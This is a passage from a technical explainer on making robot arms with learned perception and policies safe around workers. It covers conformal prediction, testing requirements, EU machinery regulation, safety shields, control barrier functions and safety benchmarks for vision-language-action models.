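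3. It searches for controllers that meet the 90% requirement and offer the best compromises between collisions and travel time.

The robot can then continue when a prediction passes both checks and wait more often when it passes neither. Using the checks this way makes robustness more useful than it is on its own, because Calinescu and colleagues found that predictions were more accurate for inputs that passed more checks.

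All these error rates come from test data and may change when conditions do. *Online Controller Synthesis for Robot Collision Avoidance* (2025) extends DeepDECS to detect such changes. The extended version then updates the network and calculates a new controller while a duplicate of the system keeps the robot running.

Engineers can also replace the camera and the perception network with a smaller network. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) trains one that takes the true state and random numbers and produces the kind of observations the controller would receive. The random numbers stand for everything else that affects the image. A network verifier can then bound the behaviour of the whole loop. The result applies to the real system only if the substitute can produce every observation that the real camera and network produce.

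### Why missed frames come in runs

Păsăreanu and colleagues assume that the test images are independent samples from the system's operating conditions and that these conditions don't change, but successive frames from one camera are not independent.

When the TaxiNet guard rejects an image, the system takes another, and in the published model it gives up after ten rejections in a row. If each image independently has a 17.9% chance of rejection, this happens about once in 30 million attempts. But low sun that spoils one image will probably spoil the next. The first model of the BERT 2 handover also made the mistake of assuming independence.

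Consider a detector in the workcell that misses the worker in 1% of frames. The camera takes 30 frames per second, and the arm can safely continue through two missed frames but not three. If misses were independent, the chance that three given frames in a row all miss the worker would be 0.01³, or one in a million. Now suppose that after one missed frame, the detector misses the next with a probability of 90%, because the worker is still bending behind the housing. The chance becomes

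0.01 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.0081,

which is 8,100 times as high. A test on shuffled photographs would give both detectors the same score. To tell them apart, an engineer has to test on continuous video and record how long each run of misses lasts. The model can then include whether the detector missed the previous frame, at the cost of up to twice as many states.

When tracking software briefly loses a worker, it can store the last detected position and enlarge the region around it where the worker could be. For a worker moving at 1.6 metres per second, the radius grows by 16 centimetres every tenth of a second. This doesn't help with a worker the software has never detected.

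### A region for the next position

Contracts and error rates describe where a person is now. To predict where a hand will be half a second later, researchers use conformal prediction, which turns past errors into a region that contains the next position with a chosen probability. Thumm and colleagues use it to put regions around predicted human poses. For a single hand and a probability of 95%, it works as follows:

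1. Record 99 movements that played no part in training. For each one, measure the distance between the predicted and the actual position of the hand.
2. Sort the 99 errors by size.
3. Take the 95th smallest as the radius. Suppose it is 14 centimetres.
4. During operation, draw a ball with this radius around each prediction.

To prove this, we rank the error of the next prediction together with the 99 old ones, from smallest to largest. If the new error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, it has a 95% probability of being among the 95 smallest. When it is among them, it is no larger than the 95th smallest old error, so the hand is inside the ball. Ties can only raise the probability. For n old errors and a permitted failure rate ε, the radius is the old error with rank (n + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up.

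The argument holds even for an inaccurate network, whose larger errors produce a larger ball. The radius is also much smaller than the worst case of 80 centimetres, which is how far a hand can travel in half a second at a maximum speed of 1.6 metres per second.

However, the hand may leave the ball in up to one prediction in 20. To lower that limit to one in 1,000, the engineer needs at least 999 recorded errors, and for one in a million, at least 999,999. With fewer, the formula gives a rank beyond the end of the list.

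The 95% is also an average, both over possible sets of recordings and over movements. With 99 recordings, about one set in 40 produces a ball so small that it contains the hand less than 90% of the time. And if four-fifths of movements are slow and the ball contains 99% of them, it may contain only 79% of the fast ones, which are likely to be the dangerous ones, and still reach 95% overall.

A body also has many joints, and Thumm and colleagues define a region for each joint at each future moment. If 20 regions each fail in 5% of predictions, the failures could, in the worst case, never overlap, so that every prediction has one wrong region. To ensure all 20 are right in 95% of predictions, an engineer can lower the failure rate of each to 0.25%, which takes at least 399 recordings.

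### Workers who react to the robot

The proof assumes that the new error is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 errors. This is true if the errors are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Independent samples from unchanging conditions are exchangeable. Ninety-nine consecutive video frames are not exchangeable with a frame from the following day, because the 99 may all come from a single 3.3-second reach.

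People can break the assumption by reacting to the robot. Suppose an engineer records the 99 movements while the arm keeps a wide distance. With the 14-centimetre ball installed, the arm works much closer to the worker, who now sometimes flinches. If this happens in one movement in ten, and the ball contains the hand in only half of these cases, the overall probability falls to

0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.905.

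The failure rate has nearly doubled, although the network and the calculation are the same as before.

The engineer can record new movements with the ball in use and calculate a new radius. But a larger ball makes the arm stay farther away, which may change the worker's behaviour again, so the process may take several rounds. A runtime monitor can also count how often the hand leaves the ball and switch to the worst-case bound if the rate rises well above 5%, but it needs many predictions to detect the change.

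### Three million hours without a failure

An engineer could instead ignore how the network works and simply test the whole cell for long enough. If dangerous failures occur independently at a constant rate of λ per hour, the probability of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one per million hours, the engineer needs a T for which a cell with exactly that rate would pass the test no more than 5% of the time:

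e^(−T/1,000,000) ≤ 0.05, so T ≥ 1,000,000 × ln 20 ≈ 3.0 million hours.

One cell would have to run day and night for 342 years, or a hundred cells for almost three and a half years. A single dangerous failure during that time raises the requirement to about 4.7 million hours. Operating conditions must also resemble normal use, so a night with nobody in the building adds very little evidence. If the manufacturer retrains the network, the old hours are no longer direct evidence about the new version.

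A second safeguard can reduce the amount of testing needed. Suppose the cell has a camera and a laser scanner, and each misses fewer than one person in 1,000. About 3,000 tests without a miss can support that figure for each device. If their misses are independent, both will miss a person less than once in a million entries. But dust or an unusual posture may affect both devices at once, so the engineer also needs evidence that their misses are independent.

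### What the law requires

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, which replaces a 2006 directive on 20 January 2027, allows machine learning in safety functions. According to the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, a third party must assess six categories of product, including safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning.

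That wording clearly covers a person detector that keeps learning while in use, but it is less clear whether it covers one whose parameters stay fixed after training. A fixed detector would still fall under another list in the Regulation, because that list includes all protective devices that detect people. The second list has its own assessment procedures.

The Regulation also requires that a machine with self-evolving behaviour stay within its defined task and movement space, and that people be able to correct it at any time. The machine must record data about its safety-related decisions and keep that data available for a year. Neither the machine nor its operators may change its settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even while it is learning. A robot that retrains its own detector would therefore need a way to show that each new version is safe. Unlike the ISO formulas,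 the Regulation covers psychological stress from interaction with a machine.

Protective devices must "remain fully effective or give a stop command". A detector that misses a worker does neither, because nothing indicates a fault. A guard like the one for TaxiNet could trigger a stop in some of these cases. None of these requirements sets a permitted rate of missed people, so an assessor can't use them to decide whether 3,000 successful tests are enough.

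The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, originally applied to machinery. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed this in July 2026, and only a few of the Act's articles now apply directly to AI in machinery. The European Commission must instead add matching requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains that the Machinery Regulation is now the main framework for AI that performs a safety function in a machine. The Machinery Regulation may apply for up to 18 months without the new AI requirements.

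The Omnibus also narrows what counts as a safety function under the AI Act. The AI's purpose must be to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, so software that only improves performance doesn't have a safety function. Such software can still count as a safety component if its failure would endanger someone.

International standards bodies have published two technical reports on the subject, which offer guidance but set no binding requirements. IBF Solutions describes ISO/TR 22100-5 (2021) as a first attempt to relate machine learning to the standard for assessing machinery risks. ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) covers the properties and risk factors of AI in safety functions, and methods for developing and controlling it.

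Companies can avoid most of these questions by keeping learned software out of the safety function. In the factory trials by Bajrami and colleagues, both companies allowed the tracking camera into a working cell only if it played no part in stopping the robot.

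## How can an unverified controller be kept within proven limits?

Companies that keep learned software out of the safety function can still let a learned policy choose a robot arm's motions. They need a verified layer, called a safety shield, that passes on a motion only while a safe way to stop remains available. In *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments*, Thumm and Althoff (2022) built such a shield for a simulated six-jointed arm on a table where a person works.

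### One cycle of the shield

The policy chooses new target positions for the joints five times a second. The shield decides 250 times a second whether the arm may keep moving towards them. Each cycle lasts 4 milliseconds and has four steps:

1. Take the next 4 milliseconds of the planned motion towards the policy's target.
2. Append a failsafe trajectory, which brakes the arm to a full stop along the same path.
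3. Compute the space that each robot link could occupy until the arm has stopped, and the space that each part of the person's body could reach in that time.
4. If these spaces do not overlap, execute the 4 milliseconds. If they do, follow the most recent failsafe trajectory that passed the check.

To make the third step fast, the shield encloses every link and every body part in a capsule, a cylinder with a half-sphere at each end. Two capsules overlap only if the distance between their centre lines is at most the sum of their radii, which takes little arithmetic to check. A whole cycle took 0.5 milliseconds on average on a laptop.

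The failsafe trajectory brakes much harder than the arm does in normal operation, which lets the arm work much closer to people. Planned motions change a joint's speed at no more than 2 radians per second squared, while failsafe trajectories may reach 10. A joint turning at 2 radians per second therefore stops in about 0.23 seconds instead of 1.13. In that time, a person moving at 2.0 metres per second, the limit assumed in this version of the shield, covers 0.45 metres instead of 2.3.

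### Why the arm stays safe indefinitely

The table follows the arm through five cycles, during which the worker leans in and then back out.

| Cycle | New plan passes? | What the arm does | Verified way to stop afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | moves towards the target | brake from the end of cycle 1 |
| 2 | yes | moves towards the target | brake from the end of cycle 2 |
| 3 | no, the worker leans in | starts braking | the rest of that braking motion |
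| 4 | no | brakes further | the rest of that braking motion |
| 5 | yes, the worker has leaned back | speeds up towards the target | brake from the end of cycle 5 |

The proof shows by induction that the last column will never contain a gap. The invariant is that, at the start of every cycle, the arm has a verified way to stop.

- **At the beginning**, the arm is at rest, and staying at rest is a way to stop.
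- **If a new plan passes**, the arm executes 4 milliseconds that the check has cleared. It ends up exactly where the appended braking motion begins, and the same check has cleared that motion too.
- **If a new plan fails**, the arm follows the next 4 milliseconds of the old braking motion. The rest of that motion is still a verified way to stop.

The old check remains valid in the third case because it covered every place the person could reach before the arm stopped. So if the invariant holds in one cycle, it holds in the next, and the arm never touches a person while moving. This is the requirement G ¬(contact ∧ moving) from the first section.

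This argument does not depend on how the policy chooses its targets, so nobody has to analyse the policy. The policy in this study has three hidden layers of 64 units, the same size as the quadrotor controller that one network verifier took 33 seconds to check and another took almost an hour. The shield's check would take the same time if the network were a thousand times larger. The proof also covers a policy that picks targets at random, as this one did for its first 5,000 training steps.

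The proof covers only safety, so it does not show that the arm ever reaches its target. It covers the algorithm but not the C++ program that implements it.

### Learning behind a shield

Thumm and Althoff used reinforcement learning, in which a policy improves by trial and error, to train one policy with the shield and one without it. Both policies worked next to a simulated person whose movements came from a motion-capture recording.

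With random targets, the unshielded arm hit the person while moving in about 20% of attempts, while the shielded arm never did. Both reached about 65% of their targets by the end of training. In 10% of the shielded attempts, the simulated person walked into the stationary arm, which the requirement permits. The remaining 25% ran out of time, mostly because the person was blocking the way.

In a second experiment, the person stood in the direct path to the target. The unshielded policy still collided in about a quarter of attempts late in training and never learned to reach the target, while the shielded policy learned to go around the person. A collision ended the attempt, so the shield probably helped by giving the policy more time to explore. Both experiments used a single recording with small shifts in position and starting time, so they provide little evidence of how well the policy would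 handle other people's movements. The safety proof does not depend on that recording.

### Allowing gentle contact

A shield that forbids any contact with a moving arm has to stop often when people work close by. SARA shield, by Thumm and colleagues, keeps the same cycle but permits contact within the energy limits described earlier. It divides the motion into short intervals. For each interval, robot link and body part, one of three conditions must hold:

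- Contact is impossible.
- Contact is possible but clamping is not, and the link's energy is below the limit for an unconstrained contact.
- Clamping is possible, and the link's energy is below the lower limit for a constrained contact.

SARA shield can rule out that the arm will clamp a hand against the bench if the hand cannot reach the bench in time, the gap between the arm link and the bench stays wider than the hand, or every point on the link is moving away from the bench.

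Checking only the closest point on the link would not be enough, because a rotating link can lift one end off the bench while the other end comes down on a hand. The shield therefore computes a lower bound on how fast any point moves away:

v − L·ω

Here v is the speed at which one end moves away from the bench, L is the length of the link including its rounded tip, and ω is how fast the link rotates towards or away from the bench. If v is 0.3 metres per second, L is 0.45 metres and the link rotates at 1 radian per second, the bound is −0.15 metres per second, so some point may be approaching the bench and the shield treats clamping as possible. At 0.5 radians per second, the bound is +0.075 metres per second and the shield can rule out clamping. The full formula also allows for measurement errors and for changes in speed during the interval.

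A gap too wide to clamp one hand could still clamp two hands on top of each other, so the shield treats body parts that might touch as one larger part. It adds their diameters and applies the lowest of their energy limits.

When clamping is possible, SARA shield compares all the kinetic energy that could go into the contact with the limit. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2026), a review of safety constraints, supports this choice. ISO's formula counts only the energy that the collision would absorb if the body part were free to move, and the review finds that this may underestimate the risk when the body part is stuck. The difference is largest for the neck, hands and arms.

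### How much work the arm gets done

To measure how much safety methods slow a robot arm, Thumm and colleagues recorded six participants doing five tasks for three minutes each, which gave 30 trials. The tasks were stacking blocks, building towers, solving a puzzle, driving screws and assembling a robot module. The researchers then simulated an arm moving between two places on the same tabletop under different safety methods. The table shows how far along its path the arm got with a blunt gripper, as a percentage of how far it got with no safety method.

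| Method | Progress | Time per check | Safe under the study's assumptions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop if anyone is within 1.17 m of the base | 6.8% | 0.09 ms | yes |
| Always stay below 0.25 m/s | 38.5% | 0.12 ms | no |
| Dynamic separation monitoring | 59.2% | 0.15 ms | yes |
| Stay below 0.25 m/s if anyone is within 0.73 m | 64.5% | 0.22 ms | no |
| Speed limit based on reflected mass | 83.4% | 1.00 ms | no |
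| SARA shield, treating every contact as clamping | 82.3% | 0.36 ms | yes |
| SARA shield | 92.6% | 0.41 ms | yes |

The earlier kind of shield, dynamic separation monitoring, stops the arm before any contact. Allowing contact raised progress from 59.2% to 82.3%, and distinguishing clamping from unconstrained contact raised it to 92.6%. SARA shield still achieved 92.5% with sharp grippers, because most possible contacts were unconstrained. The method based on reflected mass performed almost as well as SARA shield, but it assumes that the person stands still.

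The participants made these movements next to a stationary robot, so they could not react to a moving arm. In a further test, people did the same tasks while a real arm moved among them. SARA shield achieved 93.7% and dynamic separation monitoring 55.9%, close to the simulated results. The comparison with an unshielded arm was still simulated, because running one next to people would have been dangerous.

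Two more experiments tested whether the contacts were as gentle as calculated. In the first, the arm pressed down on a measuring device that imitates the stiffness of different body parts. The researchers made five measurements for each combination of five body parts and four gripper shapes, and none of these 100 measurements exceeded its force limit. They had given the shield the device's position, so the experiment tested the control of the arm but not the detection of people.

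In the second, the arm struck pendulums weighing between 1.1 and 6.1 kilograms, and the height of the swing showed how much energy each had received. That energy was always below the limit set in the shield. This is good evidence that a free body part would not receive too much energy, but weaker evidence about the arm's own energy, because a pendulum can receive less than the arm carries. If a moving mass hits an equal mass at rest and they don't bounce apart, the struck one gets only a quarter of the original kinetic energy. The researchers suspect that their contacts were not fully elastic, since the fastest ones transferred much less energy than expected.

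### When the assumptions fail

**The check assumes that the sensors locate every body part within a known error.** If they miss a hand, the check has no capsule for it and can approve a motion straight through it. The experiments above used motion tracking, which is accurate but requires special equipment around the workspace. Thumm and colleagues later replaced motion tracking with cameras and the statistical regions described in the previous section.

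They also estimated how often the camera-based system would fail dangerously. In the test data, 436 predictions, or 1.3%, had at least one joint outside its region. A wrong prediction is harmless if the person is far from the arm, so they simulated the failed predictions at 265 billion random positions around the robot. Four of these led to a contact that the shield had not predicted. From this result and the system's rate of 900,000 checks per hour, they calculated at most 0.95 dangerous failures per million hours, with 99.999% confidence.

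This calculation avoids the three million hours of testing mentioned earlier, but it depends heavily on the simulated workplace. The person is in the robot's path for only 2.3 minutes per hour, and someone there ten times as long would face roughly ten times the risk. All 436 failures come from recordings of one person. The researchers note that the figure is necessary but not sufficient for the safety level usually required of collaborative robots, which also requires measures against hardware and software faults. Their system has no backup if a component breaks.

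**No body part approaches faster than 1.6 metres per second.** If the worker in the example workcell trips and throws out a hand at 3 metres per second, the hand can be up to 0.92 metres from its measured position by the time the arm stops, instead of the 0.50 metres calculated earlier. The hand could then hit an arm that the shield had classified as out of reach, possibly while the arm is moving at full speed.

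According to CSA Group's *ISO 13855:2010*, the 2010 edition of the standard behind this limit does not cover running, jumping or falling. Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards* states that the 2024 edition uses 1.6 metres per second for walking but 2.0 for arms and hands at short distances. A shield that uses 1.6 for hands at short distances is therefore less conservative than the current standard. Thumm and colleagues used 2.0 in the camera study but removed all recordings with faster movements, so the failure rate above doesn't cover faster movements.

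**The person does not move into a harmful contact.** SARA shield accounts for the person's speed when it checks whether contact is possible, but not when it checks how hard the contact would be. Its guarantee therefore does not cover the earlier case of a hand moving quickly towards a slow arm. The shield that forbids contact has less of this problem because its arm has stopped by the time of contact, although a worker can still bruise a hand on it.

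People also move involuntarily. *Expectable Motion Unit* (2021) describes an experiment with 29 participants that measured how often a robot's motion made people jerk involuntarily at different speeds and distances. The researchers then slowed the robot whenever such a reaction was too likely. In a validation experiment, this prevented involuntary movements in five out of six cases. Slowing the robot makes the assumption more likely to hold but does not guarantee it.

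**The proof assumes that the shield has a record of everything a body part could be clamped against.** If someone leaves an unrecorded toolbox on the bench, the shield may treat a hand between the arm and the toolbox as free to move, and allow an edged gripper to strike it with about nineteen times the energy limit for a clamped hand. SARA shield also uses body measurements that 95% of people do not exceed, so someone has to tell the system if a particularly large person works next to the robot.

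The proof also assumes that the arm follows its planned path within a known error, an assumption engineers can test by conformance checking. If the gripper holds a part much heavier than the modelled load, the arm may take longer to stop and carry more energy than calculated.

### Training a policy to need fewer interventions

Each stop takes time, and sudden braking can make people uncomfortable and strain the robot. One remedy is to penalise the policy during training whenever it triggers a failsafe trajectory. Thumm, Pelat and Althoff (2023), in *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, found such a penalty hard to set. In a simulated navigation task, a penalty of 0.01 had no effect. With a penalty of 0.1, the policy prioritised avoiding the shield above all else and performed far worse at its task.

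They had more success with correcting actions before they start. The ordinary check covers only the next few milliseconds and the braking motion, so an action can pass at first and trigger a stop halfway through. A longer check covers the whole action plus braking. If it fails, the software changes the action in one of two ways:

- **Proactive replacement** tries random actions until one passes.
- **Proactive projection** looks along the straight line to the intended position for the farthest point that stays clear of the space people could reach.

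If no changed action passes, the robot takes a neutral action, such as staying where it is. The shield keeps running, so a poor correction may waste time but cannot make the arm unsafe.

In a simulated reaching task next to a person, the uncorrected policy triggered a failsafe trajectory in 2.5% of its steps, or ten times in a full 400-step attempt. Replacement and projection each reduced this to about 0.25%, or about once per full attempt. Replacement did not reduce performance, and projection reduced it only slightly. On the navigation tasks, however, replacement helped less because random sampling often failed to find a safe action.

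The researchers also tried constrained reinforcement learning, which trains the policy to stay below a set number of interventions. In the task with a person, it failed to produce a policy that both performed well and triggered fewer interventions, even after extensive tuning.

*X-Safe* (Beaudin, Krasowski and colleagues, 2026) finds a region of safe joint positions around the current one and lets the policy choose only actions within it. The paper reports less than half the performance loss of a leading alternative. The guarantee is probabilistic, so a small chance of collision remains.

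A robot can also avoid slowdowns by choosing a better time for each job. In *Learning-Based Safety-Aware Task Scheduling for Efficient Human-Robot Collaboration*, Faroni, Spanò and colleagues (2025) let a robot arm choose which of four boxes to fill while an operator moved around the same area. A neural network trained on 90 minutes of data predicted how much the safety system would slow the arm for each box. The method didn't require knowing the safety rules, which manufacturers often hide.

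This reduced the average time per task by 25% compared with random choice, from 24.7 to 18.6 seconds. In a variant where the arm gradually ran out of free boxes, the reduction was 19%. Always choosing the box farthest from the operator hardly helped, because the operator had often moved by the time the arm arrived. The safety system works independently of these choices, so a bad prediction makes the arm slower but not less safe. The method needs the job to be fairly regular, and the operator had to press a button at the start of each operation.

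### Control barrier functions

The shields above either execute the next step or brake. A control barrier function can instead adjust the motion gradually. It is a function h of the state x that is zero or positive in every permitted state and negative in every forbidden one. The controller may choose only commands u for which

ḣ(x, u) ≥ −γ·h(x),

where ḣ is the rate at which h changes and γ is a positive constant. Far from the limit, h is large and may fall quickly. Near the limit, it may fall only slowly, and at h = 0 it may not fall at all. If the inequality always holds, h can at worst shrink exponentially towards zero, so a system that starts in a permitted state stays in one.

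Take an arm that moves in a straight line towards a person who is standing still. It is d metres away, moves at speed v, can brake at a, and must stay at least C metres away. Since it needs v²/(2a) to stop, a suitable function is

h = d − v²/(2a) − C.

This is the distance left over after a full stop. If u is the arm's acceleration towards the person, then ḣ = −v − v·u/a, and the inequality becomes

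u ≤ a·(γ·h/v − 1).

The table shows the result for an arm moving at 1 metre per second that can brake at 2.5 metres per second squared, with C = 0.25 metres and γ = 2 per second.

| Distance to the person | h | Highest permitted acceleration | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.45 m | 1.00 m | +2.5 m/s² | may speed up |
| 0.95 m | 0.50 m | 0 | may keep its speed |
| 0.70 m | 0.25 m | −1.25 m/s² | must brake at half strength |
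| 0.45 m | 0 | −2.5 m/s² | must brake at full strength |

The formula never requires more than full braking as long as h is not negative, so the arm can always brake as hard as required. A larger γ lets the arm brake later and harder. In this example, h ≥ 0 means that full braking would still stop the arm in time, the same condition the shield checks in each cycle.

A real arm has several joints and can move sideways, so software writes one inequality for each pair of points on the robot and the person. It then searches the commands that satisfy every inequality for the one closest to the intended command. This command may steer the arm around the person instead of slowing it down.

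### Separation rules as a barrier

Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026) applied this idea to speed and separation monitoring in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*. Their h is the predicted minimum distance between person and robot during an emergency stop, minus a margin of 0.25 metres. They predict this distance from the person's measured speed and acceleration, assuming that the acceleration stays constant until the robot has stopped.

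Three controllers were compared in simulated runs of 15,000 seconds with the same recorded human movements. Method I lets the arm leave its path freely to avoid the person. Method II can also slow the task down, and it limits how far each joint may deviate. The baseline, modelled on industrial practice, always keeps the arm on its path and changes only its speed.

| Controller | Laps completed | Waypoints reached | Average speed, as a share of the plan | Mean path error |
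|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 41 | 100% | 15% | not compared |
| Method I | 994 | 62.9% | not applicable | 3.84 cm |
| Method II | 789 | 92.9% | 81% | 1.43 cm |

The paper's main result is that Method II had a 63% lower mean path error than Method I. This isn't an improvement on industrial practice, because the baseline never leaves its path. On a real arm, the error was 2.32 centimetres with Method I and 1.13 with Method II, a reduction of 51%.

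It is unclear how much the limit on joint deviations contributed. The paper gives the limit as 4.43 radians (about 254 degrees) for the first two joints, which would hardly restrict the arm. Unless this is a misprint, the improvement probably comes from slowing the task down.

The gain in laps over the baseline is large, but part of it comes from a weaker assumption about people. The baseline assumes that the person approaches at 1.6 metres per second, while the barrier function uses the person's measured movements. For example, a robot moving at 1 metre per second with the study's reaction time of 0.15 seconds needs 0.55 seconds and 0.35 metres to stop. If the person approaches at a steady 0.3 metres per second, the barrier function permits this robot speed at 0.77 metres. With the baseline's assumption, the required distance is 1.48 metres. If the person then lunges at 1.6 metres per second,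 the two could together cover up to 1.23 metres before the robot stops, so they could collide if they were only 0.77 metres apart.

In the test on the real arm, h sometimes became negative while the arm was still moving towards the person. Parma and colleagues explain that h fell too quickly for the arm to reverse in time, and suggest a larger margin. They do not report a collision. The mathematical guarantee is that h never becomes negative, so its assumptions did not hold in this test.

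### Comparing the two approaches

The guarantees differ mainly in what they assume about people. The shields by Thumm and colleagues cover every human movement up to a maximum speed, whereas the barrier function by Parma and colleagues relies on a prediction of how people will move. A barrier function could also use a maximum speed, which would give similar protection but lose some of the extra laps.

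Which approach is more conservative depends on what the robot does after an intervention. A barrier function can steer around a person who blocks the path, while a shield that brakes along the path has to wait. But the detour may bring the arm close to other objects or into situations a learned policy has never encountered. In *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025) tested this with a policy that had learned from human demonstrations to sort blocks. While a person took blocks from the same table, the policy succeeded in 80% of 30 attempts with a braking shield and in 43% with a barrier function. The barrier function often pushed the arm away from the positions in the demonstrations, and the policy struggled to recover.

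The difference was even larger in simulation, where across three tasks with a moving obstacle the policy succeeded in 69% of attempts with the braking shield and 4% with the barrier function. The team includes Thumm and Althoff, who developed the shield. It tested only one kind of barrier function. The results also don't apply to a robot that follows a programmed path, as in the study by Parma and colleagues, because its controller can steer back to the path after a detour.

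Both approaches are fast enough for real-time control. Römer and colleagues measured 0.20 milliseconds per step for the shield and 0.64 for the barrier function, which solves an optimisation problem each time. The solver used by Parma and colleagues missed its 2-millisecond deadline in 0.0004% of cycles, or about seven times an hour at 500 cycles per second. Their controller then repeats the previous command without checking it for the new situation. A shield whose check runs late can instead follow the failsafe trajectory it has already verified.

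## What changes when a large general-purpose model drives the robot?

A safety shield works the same way regardless of the size of the policy inside it, so it can surround a vision-language-action model, a large neural network that turns camera images and a spoken or written instruction into robot motions. But such a model lets anyone give the robot a new job in one sentence, and some of these jobs involve hazards that a check on distance and speed can't detect.

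### From a sentence to a motion

Li, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, describe three parts that these models have in common:

- The visual encoder cuts each camera image into patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers.
- The language backbone, a large language model, combines these numbers with the words of the instruction and often with the positions of the robot's joints.
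- The action decoder turns the result into commands, for instance to move the gripper 4 millimetres to the left and close it.

Some decoders pick each command from a fixed list, much as a chatbot picks its next word. Others compute the command's numerical values directly. A third kind starts from random numbers and gradually transforms them into a motion, so the same image and instruction can lead to different motions.

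Developers first train the model on images and text from the internet. They then train it to reproduce the actions in recordings of robots doing tasks, usually with a person controlling the robot.

Most large models are too slow to compute every action separately. In *Your Model Already Knows*, Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that a model called π0.5 took 243 milliseconds to compute eight actions, enough for 0.4 seconds of motion. A hand moving at 1.6 metres per second covers 64 centimetres in those 0.4 seconds, so a safety check has to run much more often than the model does.

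### Why analysis and specification fall short

OpenVLA, a publicly downloadable model, has 7 billion parameters, about 50 times as many as the largest network in the 2026 verification competition. Even a much faster verifier would need a precise description of the possible inputs, and nobody can write a formula for all the images a camera might deliver. The model also takes written instructions, which make the set of inputs larger still. A 1,000-word vocabulary allows 10³⁰ ten-word sequences. Most are nonsense, but far too many make sense to check one by one.

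A complete specification is out of reach for a similar reason. For the example workcell, an engineer can specify that a requested part must arrive. A general-purpose robot would need a different goal for each instruction, and even its prohibitions would have exceptions. "Never tilt a held object by more than 15 degrees" makes sense for a full cup, but a robot has to tilt a bottle to slide it into a wine rack.

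Engineers can still specify a few things that must never happen in any task, such as a hard collision with a person, and a shield can prevent them.

### Hazards that depend on meaning

Suppose the robot carries a cup over a worker's hand. The motion is harmless if the cup holds cold water and dangerous if it holds boiling water, but a shield that represents the robot's arm and the worker's hand as capsules computes the same result in both cases. The table compares the information a check would need for several hazards.

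| Hazard | What the check needs to know |
|---|---|
| The arm strikes a hand | Positions, speeds and moving mass |
| The gripper clamps a hand against the bench | The same, plus the position of the bench |
| The robot offers a knife blade first | Which object is a knife and which end is the blade |
| The robot pours hot liquid near a hand | What the cup contains and how hot it is |
| The robot hands over solvent when asked for water | What is in each bottle and what the person wants |

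Some of these hazards become geometric once the robot has the right labels. Let b be the direction from a knife's handle to its tip, and w the direction from the knife to the worker's hand, both as vectors of length 1. The product b·w is 1 if the blade points straight at the hand and −1 if it points straight away. A rule for handovers could be

G (offering knife → b·w ≤ −0.9),

which keeps the blade within about 26 degrees of pointing straight away. An ordinary program can check this inequality at every step. However, the rule never applies if the perception software labels the knife as a spoon, and it enforces the wrong direction if the software confuses the two ends. Park and colleagues cite earlier work that enforces meaning-dependent rules with a barrier function. The barrier function can guarantee the geometry, but not the labels.

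### Finishing a task and finishing it safely

Developers usually rank these models by how often they complete a task. In *SafeVLA-Bench*, Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured how often the models also break a safety rule along the way. They used two existing sets of simulated tasks: LIBERO, in which an arm works at a tabletop, and RoboCasa-365, in which an arm on a mobile base works in a kitchen. Across both sets, they scored 24 models on 22,500 attempts in total.

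They wrote eight kinds of rules in signal temporal logic. Three limit contact forces to 200 newtons. Another three limit how far the robot may push a neighbouring object (5 millimetres), tilt an object it carries (15 degrees) or let that object slip (2 centimetres). The last two cap the torque in each joint and forbid the arm to touch itself. Each task has tags that determine which rules apply, so the tilt rule doesn't apply to the wine rack.

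Each rule also gives a margin, which for G (force ≤ 200) is the smallest value of 200 − force during the attempt. A peak of 201 newtons gives −1, and a peak of 500 gives −300. Fan and colleagues divide the size of a violation by 200 newtons and cap the result at 1, so the two peaks get severities of 0.005 and 1. A count of violations would treat both peaks as equal.

| Model | Tasks | Completed | No rule broken | Completed, but broke a rule |
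|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-7B | tabletop | 69.4% | 77.4% | 10.8% |
| GR00T-N1.7 | tabletop | 94.2% | 72.0% | 24.0% |
| VLA-Adapter | tabletop | 97.6% | 82.0% | 17.0% |
| GigaWorld-Policy-0.1 | kitchen | 43.1% | 52.0% | 20.0% |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-1 | kitchen | 81.9% | 50.1% | 37.7% |

VLA-Adapter had the best safety score on the tabletop tasks, yet it broke a rule in 18% of attempts. In the kitchen, Xiaomi-Robotics-1 completed almost twice as many tasks as GigaWorld-Policy-0.1, but its successes were no safer, since about 46% of each model's successful attempts were unsafe.

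Some of the violations may come from the tasks or the rules rather than the models. In one kitchen task, moving an object from a drawer to the counter, every successful attempt by every model broke a rule. The simulator also smooths out brief impacts, so its peak forces are approximate. Most importantly, the scenes contain no people. Fan and colleagues took the 200-newton limit from ISO's rules for human contact and applied it to other contacts, such as those with furniture. Their results show that a model can complete many tasks and still handle things roughly, but they don't measure how often these robots would hurt someone.

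Training can reduce the violations. Fan and colleagues took 607 pairs of successful attempts by π0.5, one safe and one unsafe from the same starting position, and trained the model to prefer the safe one. On one set of tabletop tasks, the share of attempts without a violation rose from 85.0% to 90.8% on average, while the completion rate fell from 99.5% to 98.7%. The model still broke a rule in about one attempt in eleven, so it would need a separate safeguard.

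### A filter that uses the model's attention

A barrier function needs a list of obstacles, and a robot that is about to pick up a cup must not treat the cup as one. Earlier filters used a separate vision-language model to identify the target. The model was so slow that they ran it only once, before the robot started moving, so they could not track obstacles that moved later.

Park and colleagues found a faster way. Models like π0.5 contain many small components called attention heads, which compute how strongly each patch of the image should influence the next output. One of these heads reliably puts high weight on the object that the arm is about to approach. Their filter, KNOWS, uses this head 20 times a second:

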